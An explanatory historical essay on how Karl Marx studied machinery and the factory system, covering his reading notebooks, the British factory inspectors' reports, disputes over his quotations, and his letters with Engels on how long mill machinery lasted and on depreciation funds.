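# How Karl Marx studied machinery and the factory system

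## From Brussels to the British Museum: Marx's reading on machines, 1845–1851

Karl Marx (1818–1883) was a German philosopher, economist and revolutionary who spent the second half of his life in London. There he wrote *Capital* (1867), his account of how an economy of owners and wage workers functions. Its longest chapter is about machinery. Marx had studied law and philosophy and never worked in a factory. He learned about machines from books, government reports, letters and lectures, largely by copying. In November 1837, aged nineteen, he told his father that he had got into the habit of making extracts from every book he read, and he kept that habit for the rest of his life. About 150 of the notebooks in which he copied and summarised his reading survive, according to Rubel's *Les cahiers de lecture de Karl Marx* (1957).

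Marx was most concerned with the machines of the British cotton industry. By the 1840s a large Lancashire mill rose several storeys around a steam engine. Shafts and belts carried the engine's motion to every floor, where machines cleaned and combed the raw cotton, drew it out and twisted it into yarn. Elsewhere, power looms wove the yarn into cloth. Workers, many of them women and children, fed the machines and joined broken threads. Marx used the term "factory system" to mean production by power-driven machines tended by wage workers. He distinguished it from the earlier system he called "manufacture", in which an owner gathered hand workers in one workshop and divided the job among them. His example was the carriage works, where wheelwrights, harness-makers, glaziers and gilders who had once kept their own shops worked under one roof. He dated the heyday of manufacture from the middle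 of the sixteenth century to the last third of the eighteenth.

Marx uses two terms from his economics throughout his writing on machines, fixed capital and surplus value. Fixed capital means buildings and machines, which pass their value to the product over years. A spinning machine that costs £1,000 and lasts ten years adds about £100 a year to the value of the yarn. Surplus value is the value workers add beyond their wages. If a spinner adds six shillings of value in a day and is paid three, the owner keeps the other three. In Marx's theory, owners bring in machines to increase this surplus. He had not yet worked out this theory when he began reading about machinery.

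### Brussels and Manchester, 1845

Marx took up economics in Paris in 1844. On 1 February 1845 he signed a contract with the publisher Carl Leske for a two-volume critique of politics and economics. Within days, pressure from the Prussian government forced him to leave France, and he settled in Brussels. One of the notebooks he filled there, published in *Exzerpte und Notizen Sommer 1844 bis Anfang 1847* (1998), deals mainly with the "machinery question", the public debate over whether machines helped or harmed the people who worked with them. He found the authors he read on the subject in a bibliography by the French economist Adolphe Blanqui, and he read the two British ones in French translation.

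Marx took only a few sentences from Auguste de Gasparin's *Considérations sur les machines* (1835). Gasparin held that philosophy and religion had proclaimed freedom and equality but had been unable to bring them about, and that machines would do so. Marx considered him an unconditional worshipper of machines.

Marx gave far more room to Charles Babbage (1791–1871), the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines. Babbage's *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) analyses workshops as a mathematician might. Babbage argued that dividing a job into steps lets the employer buy exactly the amount of skill and training each step needs. He also argued that once experience has settled the best number of steps and of workers for each, a firm whose workforce is not an exact multiple of the total number of workers required will produce at a higher cost. Marx noted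 this as one cause of the colossal size of industrial establishments. He also copied Babbage's definition of a machine as a union of simple tools, one for each operation, all driven by a single motor.

Babbage was optimistic about the effect of machinery on workers. He argued that a manufacturer adopts a new machine only if it lets him undercut his rivals, who then have to adopt it too, so output rises and the price falls. The manufacturer cuts wages, and perhaps hours, while he looks for cheaper materials, better machines or a better arrangement of the factory. If he finds them, he can sell more at the lower price, and profits and wages return to their earlier level. Machines therefore displace hand labour at first, but cheaper goods raise consumption, which absorbs some of that labour and often all of it. The outcome depends on how much more people buy when the price drops, and on what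 the displaced workers live on in the meantime. Marx copied the argument without comment, but he did remark that Babbage assumed masters and workers had identical interests. He also recorded Babbage's warning that strikes and unions would only drive manufacturers to install more machines or move the factory elsewhere, which seems inconsistent with that assumption.

Andrew Ure (1778–1857) was a Scottish chemist who championed the mill owners. Blanqui thought his *Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835) rather superficial and accused it of playing down the abuses of English industry. Ure defined the factory system as "a vast automaton" of mechanical and intellectual organs that work together without interruption, all subordinate to a self-moving force. He pointed out that Adam Smith had written when this system was barely known, and so had taken the division of labour for the great principle of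 industrial progress, a principle Ure thought machinery had replaced. In his view, the constant aim of mechanical improvement was to do without human labour altogether, and skilled labour first, because the more skilful the worker, the more wilful and intractable he became. Marx underlined a passage in which Ure wrote that most factories produce beyond their orders and export the surplus at prices that ruin foreign competitors, because they would otherwise have to give up large-scale production.

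Ure was useful to a critic because he praised the factory for the same things its opponents condemned, and nobody could accuse him of hostility to it. Marx's own view is harder to make out, because the Brussels notebooks contain almost no commentary. The notebooks' editors infer from his choice of passages that he cared much more about the economic and social side of machinery than the technical side, and the extracts support this. In 1845 he could have explained why an owner buys a machine, but probably not how the machine worked.

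That July Marx travelled to Manchester with his friend Friedrich Engels, who later became a partner in a cotton firm there. Marx and Engels's *Exzerpte und Notizen Juli 1845 bis Dezember 1850* (2015) prints four of the nine notebooks Marx filled there in July and August, and its editors think an advance of 1,500 francs from Leske helped to pay for the trip. Although London and the British Museum were nearer, Manchester was the centre of the cotton industry, with its steam-driven looms, warehouses and trading houses, and Engels had lived there from 1842 to 1844 and knew the local radicals. The two men read at Chetham's Library, one of the oldest public libraries in Britain, and had a subscription library and the Athenaeum nearby. Marx had done his reading on machines in Brussels, and in Manchester he copied from works on money, trade, taxes, population and the Corn Laws, and at length from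 the English socialists Robert Owen and John Francis Bray.

### The reading room and the five weeks

Leske's book never appeared. The contract lapsed after two years, chiefly because Marx kept changing his plan and could not finish his studies. The revolutions of 1848–1849 then took him away from economics altogether. After their defeat, he moved to London in 1849. The British Museum, which then housed the national library, admitted him as a reader on 12 June 1850. Its famous domed reading room opened only in 1857, as The Art Newspaper (2024) notes. At the time, Marx worked in an older room with such bad air that the historian Thomas Carlyle complained of a headache whenever he went in.

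On 21 May 1851 Marx told Engels that he was now always in the library from ten in the morning until seven in the evening. On 27 June he wrote to his friend Joseph Weydemeyer that he was mostly there from nine until seven. Those were good weeks, and we can't assume he kept such hours all year. On 2 April he had complained of a sudden hindrance to his library work, and on 31 July he told Engels that he would have finished long ago if the interruptions had not been so great.

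Marx was trying to finish his book on economics, which he called his "Economy". MEGA's *Einführung* (2023), the introduction to a volume of the critical edition of Marx and Engels, the *Marx-Engels-Gesamtausgabe*, gives the fullest account of its progress. By March 1851 Marx had summed up his reading on money. On 2 April he expected to finish at the library in five weeks and then write. He spent most of those weeks on the great systematic economists, James Steuart, Adam Smith and David Ricardo, and ended with more questions than he had started with. Earlier editors of the notebooks suggest that rereading Ricardo showed him contradictions he had not expected, which led him to read Ricardo's followers and critics. From mid-May he read about wages and the condition of workers. In July he turned to the rent of land, which led him to soil fertility and so to agricultural chemistry, and then to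 the dispute over whether food supply could keep up with population. In August he read about colonies and pre-capitalist societies. He told Weydemeyer that the material was "so damnably many-branched" that he could not finish for another six to eight weeks, and that at some point one simply had to break off by force.

Marx looked for a publisher through Hermann Ebner, an intermediary in Frankfurt who was also an informer for the Austrian police. He tried Cotta and then Rütten and Löwenthal, whose refusal reached him at the beginning of October. According to MEGA, this search probably affected the course of his reading, which is plausible, since he had no deadline without a publisher. A contract might not have helped much, though, because he had signed one in 1845 and still not finished the book. By 1853, when the series ended, he had filled the 24 notebooks now known as the London Notebooks.

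### The technology notebook

The notebook on technology dates from the autumn of 1851. Editors call it Notebook XV, although Marx pencilled XVII on it and gave the same number to another notebook. Yoshida (1983), in *J.H.M. Poppe's "History of Technology" and Karl Marx*, dates the writing to September to October. According to MEGA, Marx may have begun earlier, alongside his reading on agricultural chemistry, because a stray line about farming recipes in China seems to come from the chemist Justus Liebig, whose work he was copying in July and August. The notebook has 44 pages, which Yoshida breaks down as follows.

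| Work copied | Published | Pages in the notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Poppe, *Mechanics of the 18th Century* | 1807 | one sentence |
| Poppe, *Textbook of General Technology* | 1809 | 2 to 3 |
| Poppe, *Physics*, as applied in the trades | 1830 | 6 to 7 |
| Poppe, *History of Mathematics* | 1828 | 1 |
| Poppe, *History of Technology*, three volumes | 1807–1811 | 26 |
| Ure, *Dictionary of Arts, Manufactures and Mines*, German edition | 1843–1844 | 7 to 8 |
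| Beckmann, *History of Inventions* | 1780–1805 | less than 1 |

Technology here meant the study of how people process materials for use in crafts, workshops and factories, rather than machines themselves. Johann Beckmann (1739–1811), a professor at Göttingen, had given this new science its name in 1772. In 1806 he proposed a "general" technology, in which scholars would take a purpose shared by many trades, list every means that any trade used to achieve it, and state the conditions under which each means worked. Beckmann hoped to improve industry by enabling skilled masters to try tools and processes that had worked in other trades.

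Johann Heinrich Moritz Poppe (1776–1854) carried out the plan. The son of a Göttingen watchmaker, he had practised the craft himself. He met Beckmann as a student and later held the chair of technology at Tübingen. In the *Textbook* he reduced all work on materials to five operations, and Marx copied the list: breaking bodies up or separating their parts, as in milling grain; loosening the hold that particles have on one another or on other bodies; joining separate parts; pressing parts closer together, which makes a body denser and, if it is solid, stronger; and giving bodies a shape. Poppe added various auxiliary tasks and devices. His scheme puts a miller and a papermaker pounding rags in the same category, though their trades have little in common. Marx wrote down every division and section title and then picked out examples, often the most striking ones. Poppe's approach to work differs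 from anything in Babbage or Ure because it starts from what happens to the material and leaves out wages and prices.

Marx copied more on clocks and watches (124 lines) than on any other subject in Poppe's *History of Technology*, followed by mills (107 lines). Together they make up more than a quarter of the lines that Yoshida lists. Poppe traced the grain mill from the hand mill through the Roman water wheel to the eighteenth century, and showed how mathematicians such as Newton, Euler and the Bernoullis had worked on practical problems with wheels, gearing and friction. He also discussed Christiaan Huygens's pendulum clock at length and described watch factories in which makers of wheels, springs, chains, dials and hands worked side by side. Some of this emphasis must be Poppe's own, since he had already published on the history of watches. Marx drew no conclusions from this material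 in 1851, but did so when he reread the notebook in 1863.

Poppe was a poor guide to the modern factory. His history stops at the end of the eighteenth century, he liked to find German origins for inventions, and according to Yoshida he had explained the steam engine in print without having seen one. Marx's extracts from Poppe contain just 22 lines on cotton and cotton spinning, the industry on which the factory system rested. The German edition of Ure's *Dictionary* made up for some of this. Its editors, Karl Karmarsch and Friedrich Heeren, had added new articles, and Marx took details of cotton spinning, bleaching and flax from it. He also took an account of the steam engine and copied the elaborate drawing that accompanied it by hand. Zhang and Wang (2025), in *The Dialectics of Labour, Machinery, and Capital*, note that Marx summarised only a few passages from the first two of Beckmann's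 five volumes, on subjects such as spirits and tulips.

### Why technology?

In April 1851 Marx's friend Roland Daniels, a physician in Cologne, wrote to him that science had outgrown production in many branches, and proposed an encyclopaedia to prove this trade by trade. He urged Marx to devote himself entirely to the natural sciences, and to technology in particular, once the economic work was finished: "Only the natural sciences can liberate the world." Marx's replies are lost. MEGA suggests that the letter may have given him an additional push, and the evidence supports little more than that. Daniels also wanted him to rework the basic concepts of physics critically, but the physics Marx read was a handbook for the trades, and he began reading Poppe some months after the letter, with the economics still unfinished.

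Wilhelm Liebknecht, a fellow exile who met Marx in the summer of 1850, recalled decades later that Marx was full of enthusiasm for a model of an electric railway and convinced that natural science would bring about a new revolution. There is no reason to doubt the enthusiasm, since Marx's letters of spring 1851 asked friends what they thought of applying electricity to farming. But it was already more than a year old when he read Poppe, and it hardly explains the 107 lines on mills.

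The Great Exhibition, the first large international show of industry, is the obvious candidate, but the evidence linking it to the notebook is weak. It was open in London from the beginning of May to 11 October 1851, while Marx was at the museum every day he could manage. Yoshida states that Marx saw it and that it gave him an occasion to study technology, but cites only another of his own papers. The editors of MEGA, who had the whole correspondence, found nothing to connect the notebook with the Exhibition. The notebook's contents also count against a link, since every book in it is in German and most were decades old, while the world's newest machines were on show across town. Marx did use a book about the Exhibition, but he copied from it mainly in the early 1860s, so it is not evidence of a link in 1851.

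Marx was more likely filling a gap in his knowledge. He had already studied agricultural chemistry to understand rent, and industrial processes were a similar gap. Siegfried Menzel, whom MEGA cites, points out that Marx had copied a history of the British labouring population earlier that year and found no technical detail in it. Hans-Peter Müller, also cited there, thinks he was rounding off his economics with some neighbouring subjects. Marx's own account is close to Müller's. On 13 October 1851 he told Engels that he had lately been cramming technology, its history and agronomy at the library, to get "at least some sort of notion of the muck". He may have been playing down his interest, as he often did with Engels, but his next step fits this account. By the end of the month he had started another notebook and gone back to economics, reading the eighteenth-century writer Richard Price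 on the national debt.

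## The factory inspectors' reports as evidence

Marx needed the factory inspectors' reports, which the British government published every half-year, to learn how many spindles a Lancashire worker minded and for how many hours a day. He could not have found this in the books in his technology notebook. The reports belonged to the Blue Books, the printed reports and papers of Parliament, named for the colour of their covers. In 1865 the MP William Ewart repeated the joke that the best way to hide a question was to bury it in a Blue Book. Marx's son-in-law Paul Lafargue remembered Marx reading them from cover to cover, as Althofer (2023) recounts in *Reanimating Factory Reports*.

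### The inspectors

The Factory Act of August 1833 was the first British factory law to have much effect. It applied to textile mills and forbade owners to employ children under nine. Children between nine and thirteen could work up to 48 hours a week and had to attend school for about two hours a day. Young people under eighteen could work up to twelve hours a day, but not at night. In 1844 Parliament cut children's hours to six and a half a day and gave women the same protection as young people. In 1847 it limited women and young people to ten hours a day.

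To enforce the Act, the government appointed four inspectors, each in sole charge of a district and answerable only to the Home Secretary. At first they could make regulations and fine offenders on the spot, as Martin explains in *Leonard Horner*. Parliament took away their powers as magistrates in 1844, so they had to bring every case before local benches, where mill owners sometimes sat. The inspectors had eight sub-inspectors among them in 1833, fifteen in 1845 and twenty in 1864. Since the country had 5,117 textile factories in 1856, even twenty sub-inspectors would each have had more than 250 to watch.

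Leonard Horner (1785–1864) was the most active of the four. The son of an Edinburgh linen merchant, he had spent some 25 years in business, become known as a geologist and had an unhappy spell running the new University of London. He inspected Scotland first, then Lancashire from 1836 to 1859. He visited mills himself whenever he could and left few decisions to his sub-inspectors. Because parents produced doubtful baptismal certificates, he experimented with judging children's ages from their height and teeth. He also dined with the leading manufacturers and sometimes stayed the night at their houses. He prosecuted only when persuasion had failed, partly because magistrates acquitted defendants on technicalities or set trivial fines.

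Horner was not hostile to profit, and in 1837 he argued that somewhat shorter hours, better conditions and schooling would increase output. He was answering the economist Nassau Senior, who had argued that cotton mills made their whole profit in the last hour of the working day, so a shorter day would ruin them. At the time Horner still agreed with Senior that a law to stop the machinery before twelve hours were up would be disastrous, but he later gave up this view and supported the ten-hour day.

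He wrote his reports partly to get the law changed, and the Home Office often told him to revise them. In 1856 he refused to remove a statement that certain magistrates and manufacturers were deliberately flouting the intention of the law on accidents. His campaigning makes the reports livelier than most official papers, but it also means that Marx was often reading one side of a dispute.

### The *Tribune* articles

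Marx wrote for the *New-York Daily Tribune* from 1851 to 1862. In April 1857 he based two articles on the inspectors' reports for the half-year to 31 October 1856. *The English Factory System* (1857) is almost all statistics, which the inspectors compiled from schedules that the mill owners filled in. The main totals for all textile factories in the United Kingdom are as follows.

| | 1838 | 1850 | 1856 |
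|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | 4,217 | 4,600 | 5,117 |
| Horsepower (nominal) | 102,069 | 134,217 | 161,435 |
| Power looms | 115,793 (1836) | 301,445 | 369,205 |
| Spindles | not given | 25,638,716 | 33,503,580 |
| Workers | 423,400 | 596,082 | 682,497 |

The number of spindles per worker rose from 43 in 1850 to 49 in 1856, an increase of 14 per cent. This measure is crude, because the workers include weavers and others who never touched a spindle, but the upward direction is clear enough. Marx instead calculated that mills employed about four people per horsepower at all three dates, while each horsepower drove more and more machinery. The returns support this, with 191 spindles per horsepower in 1850 and 208 in 1856.

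However, nominal horsepower was a poor measure of what an engine could do. Marx quoted the engineer James Nasmyth, who estimated that the same weight of engine did at least 50 percent more work than before, but Marx still used the nominal figures. If Nasmyth was right, the number of workers per unit of real power had probably fallen, and the constant ratio of four workers per nominal horsepower was an artifact of how owners rated their engines.

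Marx was most interested in what he called "the law of concentration". The average cotton-spinning factory grew from 14,000 spindles in 1850 to 17,000 in 1856. Over the same years the woollen trade added 3,757 horsepower but only eight factories. In weaving, the average number of looms per manufacturer fell, which he attributed to the power loom's late arrival in many branches. His figures support the late arrival, since the number of power looms outside cotton rose from about 7,000 in 1836 to 70,000 in 1856.

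Marx did not always check the figures he copied. He wrote that between 1838 and 1850 the number of children had grown more slowly than the workforce. But in the table just above that sentence, children under thirteen rise from 5.9 to 6.1 per cent of all workers, which means their number had grown faster, so either the table or the sentence is wrong.

The other article, Marx's *Condition of Factory Laborers* (1857), is much angrier. He reported 1,919 machinery accidents in six months, twenty of them fatal, and called the number appalling. The total, about one accident for every 356 textile workers, includes bruises as well as amputations. The inspectors also had a reason to dwell on accidents that year. They had campaigned for two decades to make owners fence dangerous machinery, and in 1856 Parliament had weakened the fencing law and handed disputes to arbitrators skilled in building the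 machines. The inspectors objected that engineers and machine-makers depended on the mill owners for business. This explains why the twenty deaths were so prominent, but it does not make them doubtful.

The same article is good evidence of what the inspectors could not see. Some mills paid servants at inns and railway stations to warn them that an inspector was coming. If he arrived after six in the evening, the owner stopped the machinery and hurried the workers out by several doors. In some mills somebody put out the gas, leaving the sub-inspector in the dark among the machines. To bring a charge he had to swear that people had been working at illegal hours, and finding them beside a stationary machine was not enough. The inspectors reported that illegal overworking was increasing, but because it was so hard to detect, they could hardly have known whether owners were cheating more or being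 caught more often.

The inspectors also saw only the industries that the law covered. In 1838 hand-loom weavers and their families numbered about 800,000, nearly twice the workforce of all the textile factories, and no inspector visited them. Not all the inspectors were as conscientious as Horner. Martin describes James Stuart, the inspector for Scotland until 1849, as lax and possibly corrupt.

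Marx kept up with the reports. In February 1859, in *The State of British Manufactures*, he told his American readers that he was sending his "usual abstract" of them. In July 1860, in *The State of British Manufacturing Industry*, he noted how the government had divided Horner's district after Horner retired. Alexander Redgrave, one of the inspectors who took over part of it, now had 3,075 factories and printworks to look after.

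### From the reports to *Capital*

Marx used the reports most heavily in two chapters of *Capital*, on the working day and on machinery. Apostolidis (2023), in *Night-Labour, Social Reproduction and Political Struggle in the 'Working Day' Chapter*, notes that Marx quotes the inspectors at length in sprawling footnotes. Some of the best material came from Horner, whom Marx praised in *Capital* for his services to the English working class. Horner calculated how much an owner could lengthen the working day by stealing minutes. The owner starts a quarter of an hour early, stops a quarter of an hour late, and takes ten minutes from breakfast and twenty from dinner. This adds an hour a day from Monday to Friday and, with another forty minutes on Saturday, five hours and forty minutes a week, or about 27 working days over a year of fifty weeks. The calculation suited Marx's theory, in which every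 extra minute worked for the same wages yielded surplus value.

In the machinery chapter, Marx argued that once the law stopped owners from lengthening the working day, they tried to get more labour out of each hour by running the machines faster and giving each worker more machinery to mind. The shorter day made this possible, he said, because people can keep up an effort for ten or eleven hours that they could not sustain for twelve. He called this making labour more intense, and he thought it raised surplus value much as a longer day had done.

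Marx took his neatest evidence from Horner. In April 1844 Robert Gardner, who owned two large mills at Preston, cut the working day from twelve hours to eleven. After about a year he was getting the same output at the same cost. Marx set aside the spinning rooms, where Gardner had also speeded up the machines by two per cent, and looked at the weaving, where only the hours had changed. Average weekly earnings there rose from 10s. 1½d. before the change to 10s. 3½d. in the ten weeks after it. Since earnings depended on output, the weavers were producing slightly more in eleven hours than they had in twelve.

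This was good evidence that people could work harder in a shorter day. But it came from one firm whose owner had volunteered, and the figures for weaving compare the winter and early spring with the ten weeks that followed. Horner was also glad of the result, because it supported what he had told Senior in 1837 and he wanted to persuade manufacturers that shorter hours would cost them nothing. Marx used the same result to draw the unwelcome conclusion that the workers had made up for the lost hour by working harder.

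For the country as a whole, Marx went back to the report he had used in 1857. The inspectors had calculated that if the machinery of 1856 had needed as much power as that of 1850, the mills would have required about 175,000 horsepower, whereas owners reported only 161,435. Marx quoted these figures in *Capital* without comment, as a sign of how much more machinery each engine now drove. The inspectors seem to have reached 175,000 by scaling up the power with the number of spindles, which had risen by 31 per cent. Looms had risen by only 22 per cent, and using them instead gives about 164,000. The true saving was therefore between 3,000 and 14,000 horsepower, so the inspectors' figure proves little more than that there was a saving.

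A bigger difficulty is that neither figure shows that anybody was working harder. More machinery per engine shows that engines had improved, and more spindles per worker could mean only that newer machines needed less attention. The returns in the 1857 article also give spindles only for 1850 and 1856, both after the Act of 1847, so they cannot show that shorter hours caused the change. Marx's evidence of harder work came from Gardner's weavers and from what the inspectors and others had seen in the mills. One inspector suggested in 1861 that the exhausting attention fast machinery demanded might be one cause of the high death rate from lung disease.

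### Selection and misquotation

On 24 August 1867 Marx told Engels that Blue Books had reached him while he was finishing *Capital*, and that he was delighted to see them confirm his theoretical results. According to Althofer, he delayed the book to take in two official reports of 1866, on child labour and public health. A writer who goes through thousands of pages of testimony with his conclusions already formed will find plenty to support them, and Marx never explained how he chose his passages. This is less of a concern for his argument about the intensity of labour, because he had the inspectors' evidence well before he finished the theory. In April 1857, before he had written a full draft of his economics, he was already drawing on the inspectors to report that mills had fewer hands in proportion to machinery and ran their machines faster.

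Marx's handling of quotations is easier to test. In the *Tribune* in 1857, he quoted Horner as writing that the profit from illegal overwork was "a greater temptation than the manufacturers can resist". The English edition of *Capital* has the same passage, but there the profit appears "to many, a greater temptation than they can resist". By dropping "to many" in the *Tribune*, Marx turned a remark about some owners into one about all of them. The later version is fairer, though his daughter Eleanor may deserve the credit, since she restored the original English of the quotations for that edition.

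He also mixed his own opinions with the inspectors'. At the end of *Condition of Factory Laborers* he listed what their reports "prove beyond doubt". The list combines their findings on machinery and speed, in nearly their own words, with his own claim that owners and workers were close to "actual social war", and a reader in New York could not have told them apart.

Two Cambridge scholars, J. R. Tanner and F. S. Carey, made much graver charges in 1885, two years after Marx's death. They accused him of cutting words that weakened his case, and of joining statements from different parts of a report and printing them as one quotation. They thought the evidence might not prove deliberate falsification, but they accused him of "an almost criminal recklessness in the use of authorities". The Marshall Library's *Cambridge Economic Club Papers* lists their paper, on Marx's use of the Blue Books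 in the machinery chapter, among those read to the club that May Term. The historian Paul Johnson revived it in *Intellectuals*, and mullrae's forum thread *Marx and the bluebooks* reproduces Johnson's summary along with a reply by the historian Eric Hobsbawm.

The one topic Johnson names is the sewing machine. They held that Marx had used the Blue Books to prove the opposite of what the books established. In *Capital* Marx conceded that women working at sewing machines earned more than women sewing by hand at home. He then argued that the machines crushed the weakest hand workers, and added that deaths from starvation in London had risen as machine sewing spread. Whatever the Blue Books contained, the rise in deaths is weak evidence against the machines, because starvation and machine sewing could both have increased over the same ten years without one causing the other.

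Hobsbawm replied that the facts were black enough to make falsification unnecessary, and that the two critics were really angry about Marx's unfairness to capitalists. He may be right about their motives, but his reply does not answer the charge about spliced quotations. One of Marx's defenders on the forum answers the critics by citing Engels's preface to the fourth German edition of *Capital*, part of which Engels reprinted in *Brentano vs Marx*. But that preface deals with a different quarrel, over a budget speech by William Gladstone.

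Engels wrote in 1883 that Marx's quotations from the Blue Books served as simple documentary proof. Althofer doubts this, because Marx arranged the material for its effect on the reader and used a good deal of horror. Engels later reported that Eleanor Marx had checked the quotations in *Capital* against their sources and traced all but one. Her search makes invented sources very unlikely, but it does not show whether the words Marx left out mattered, which was Tanner and Carey's complaint.

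## What Engels and the Manchester cotton trade supplied

The factory inspectors counted spindles, engines and accidents, but they did not examine the owners' account books. So Marx asked Friedrich Engels (1820–1895), who worked in the trade, how long a mill kept its machines and what the owner did with the money he set aside to replace them.

### Engels at Ermen & Engels

Engels's father, a textile manufacturer in the Rhineland, was a partner in Ermen & Engels, which made cotton thread near Manchester. Engels learned the business during his first stay in the city, from 1842 to 1844. He then wrote *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), which opens with the spinning machines and the steam engine. In his view, they had set off an industrial revolution and created the English working class. He described workers in a spinning mill as mostly joining broken threads, which took nimble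 fingers and little strength, so owners could replace men with women and children. He also argued that every improvement in machinery threw more people out of work. The book has far less on what machines cost their owners, which Marx later wanted to know.

Engels returned to the firm in November 1850 as a clerk, became a partner in 1864 and left in 1869. He handled correspondence and sales at the office in town, and he knew the cotton market better than the machines. In a letter of 23 September 1852, he estimated that the steam power of the Lancashire cotton industry had nearly doubled in ten years, from 30,000 horsepower to almost 55,000. On 18 February 1858, he reported that seven-eighths of the spinning firms were back on full time. He had earlier told Marx the highest cotton price at which they could afford to work full time.

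### How long does a machine last?

On 2 March 1858, while writing the *Grundrisse*, his first full economic draft, Marx asked Engels how often "your factory" replaced its machinery. He cited Babbage's claim that Manchester renewed most of its machines every five years on average, but found it hard to believe. He thought the replacement period would help to explain why industry had gone through booms and slumps lasting several years since large factories took hold.

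Engels replied two days later that Babbage was quite wrong. The best guide, he said, was the percentage by which an owner wrote down his machinery each year for wear and repairs. This was normally 7½ per cent of the original cost, so the owner recovered the whole price in 13⅓ years. In Engels's example, machinery worth £10,000 loses £750 in the first year, and the owner adds what he spent on repairs to the balance.

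Engels then worked out what a five-year life for machinery would mean. Machinery made up about three-quarters of a manufacturer's capital. Writing off a fifth of it every year would cost him 15 per cent of his whole capital, so he would have to make 25 per cent to keep the usual profit of 10 per cent. If he wrote off 7½ per cent of the machinery a year, he would need less than 16 per cent. A rival with older machines could therefore undercut him, and Engels thought that anyone foolish enough to replace his machinery every five years would fail at the first change in trade.

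Engels also reported that his own firm ran machines at least twenty years old, and that some of the ramshackle mills nearby had thirty-year-old machines. Most machines had only a few parts that wore out in five or six years, and owners could replace those parts and fit most of the recent improvements to the old frames. He put the shortest realistic life of a machine at ten years.

In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*, Babbage wrote that owners usually expected an improved machine to pay for itself in five years and a better one to supersede it in ten. This was not quite the claim Marx and Engels attacked, because Marx seems to have mistaken the payback period for the machine's lifetime. Babbage's ten years is close to the lower limit of Engels's own estimate.

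On 5 March Marx thanked Engels and wrote that thirteen years fitted the theory well enough, since it roughly matched the interval between major crises. He compared economists who averaged fixed and circulating capital together to physiologists who calculated how long the body took to renew itself but forgot the skeleton. He accepted that different factors also shaped the course of crises, but he wanted to find one cause of the cycle in the material conditions of large-scale industry.

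A replacement cycle of 13⅓ years is a poor match for Britain's crises, which came about ten years apart, in 1825, 1836–37, 1847 and 1857. Three such cycles would last about as long as four intervals between crises. The 7½ per cent was also a bookkeeping charge that covered repairs, and Engels had just told Marx that machines kept running long after the owner had written them off.

Even a ten-year life would not produce a cycle by itself. If owners buy their machines in different years, they also replace them in different years, and orders to the machine-makers stay steady unless something makes the owners buy together. Marx addressed this in the second volume of *Capital*, which Engels published in 1885, after Marx's death. He put the average life of machinery in the main industries at ten years and argued that a crisis is always the starting point for a wave of new investment. On that account,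 the life of machines might explain why slumps recur at a certain interval once they have begun, but it can't explain the first one.

Engels's percentage can be checked against a mill's accounts in Marx's letter of 5 March. Marx had copied them from the first report of the Factory Commissioners, the officials who investigated factory labour in 1833. The mill set aside 6½ per cent a year for wear and tear, which implies a life of about fifteen years, so Engels's figure was not peculiar to his own circle.

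### The replacement fund

An owner who recovers part of the price of his machines every year but replaces them only when they wear out has that money in hand for years. Marx called it the replacement fund. On 20 August 1862 he gave the example of a firm with £12,000 of machinery that lasts twelve years. The firm adds £1,000 a year to the price of its goods to cover wear. Marx compared the machinery to a horse with ten working years in it, which does not die by a tenth each year. The engineer James Nasmyth had also observed that some machines ran better in their second year than in their first. Marx asked whether the owner could use the fund to expand without drawing on his profits, and thought this might partly explain why capital grew faster in countries with a great deal of machinery.

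The American Civil War had cut off most of the raw cotton, and in early September Engels wrote that he was very busy with the speculation in cotton. Five years later, on 24 August 1867, Marx recalled that Engels had at some point disagreed with his idea "somewhat superficially". Marx had then found the same idea in the work of the economist J. R. McCulloch and dropped it, convinced that no idea of McCulloch's could be right. He was now writing the end of his second volume and needed an answer, so he asked Engels to give it "without theorising, in purely practical terms".

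Engels wrote back on 26 August that the owner had the use of the fund for four and a half years on average. With ten yearly instalments, the owner holds the first for nine years before he needs it and the last for none. Engels was not sure what this meant for economics, and he wanted to ask other manufacturers how they kept their books before sending figures. Ermen & Engels took its percentage each year from what remained after the previous deduction, so in theory it never finished writing off a machine. In 1858 Engels had based his figure of 13⅓ years on deductions from the original cost. Under his firm's method, a machine bought for £1,000 would still be on the books at about £354 after that time.

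The next day Engels confirmed that the general rule was to deduct from the original cost, and he sent two schedules. Both start with £1,000 of machinery bought on 1 January 1856, and for simplicity both write off 10 per cent a year.

In the first schedule the owner invests each £100 at 5 per cent interest. Engels calculated that the owner would have £1,252 11s. after ten years, but the correct sum is about £1,258. The mistake is in the line for 1865, where Engels gave 5 per cent of £954 18s. as £42 15s. instead of £47 15s. The missing £5 and a year's interest on it account for the difference.

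In the second schedule the owner spends the money on new machines as soon as he has it. Engels let each pound stand for one spindle with its share of the preparatory machinery. In 1857 the owner writes off £100 and buys 100 spindles. In 1858 he writes off £100 on the old machines and £10 on the new ones and buys 110 spindles, and his purchases continue to grow by a tenth every year.

| 1 January | Spindles bought | Spindles at work | Value left in that purchase on 1 January 1866 (£) |
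|---|---|---|---|
| 1856 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1857 | 100 | 1,100 | 10 |
| 1858 | 110 | 1,210 | 22 |
| 1859 | 121 | 1,331 | 36 |
| 1860 | 133 | 1,464 | 53 |
| 1861 | 146 | 1,610 | 73 |
| 1862 | 161 | 1,771 | 97 |
| 1863 | 177 | 1,948 | 124 |
| 1864 | 195 | 2,143 | 156 |
| 1865 | 214 | 2,357 | 193 |
| 1866 | 236 | 1,593 | 236 |

At the start of 1866 the original thousand spindles are worn out, and the owner has 1,593 newer ones. He has enlarged his plant by about 60 per cent without putting any profit into machinery. The last column adds up to £1,000, so the larger plant is worth no more than the original plant was when new.

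Engels made another mistake when he calculated the average number of spindles the owner had used. He added up the ten years from 1856 to 1865, got 15,934 and divided by eleven, which gave 1,449. Dividing by ten gives 1,593, the same as the closing number. The two must match because the owner buys a tenth of his current stock each year, and ten such purchases add up to the average stock.

The effect is real, and German business economists rediscovered it in the twentieth century. But it has limits that Engels did not mention. The owner has 2,357 spindles in 1865. When the first batch wears out, he loses a third of his capacity at once. If he carries on in the same way, his plant settles at about 1,818 spindles and stops growing. The extra spindles also need cotton, workers and floor space. By Engels's later estimate, the owner would have to find another £120 to £150 in working capital for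 593 more spindles.

On 31 August Marx acknowledged the calculations only with the word "Thanks", but the idea appears in the second volume of *Capital*, where he wrote that owners can enlarge production with money recovered from worn machinery. He distinguished this from accumulation proper, in which they turn surplus value into new capital. This agrees with Engels's second schedule, in which the number of spindles rises but their value does not.

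### Questions about the mill floor

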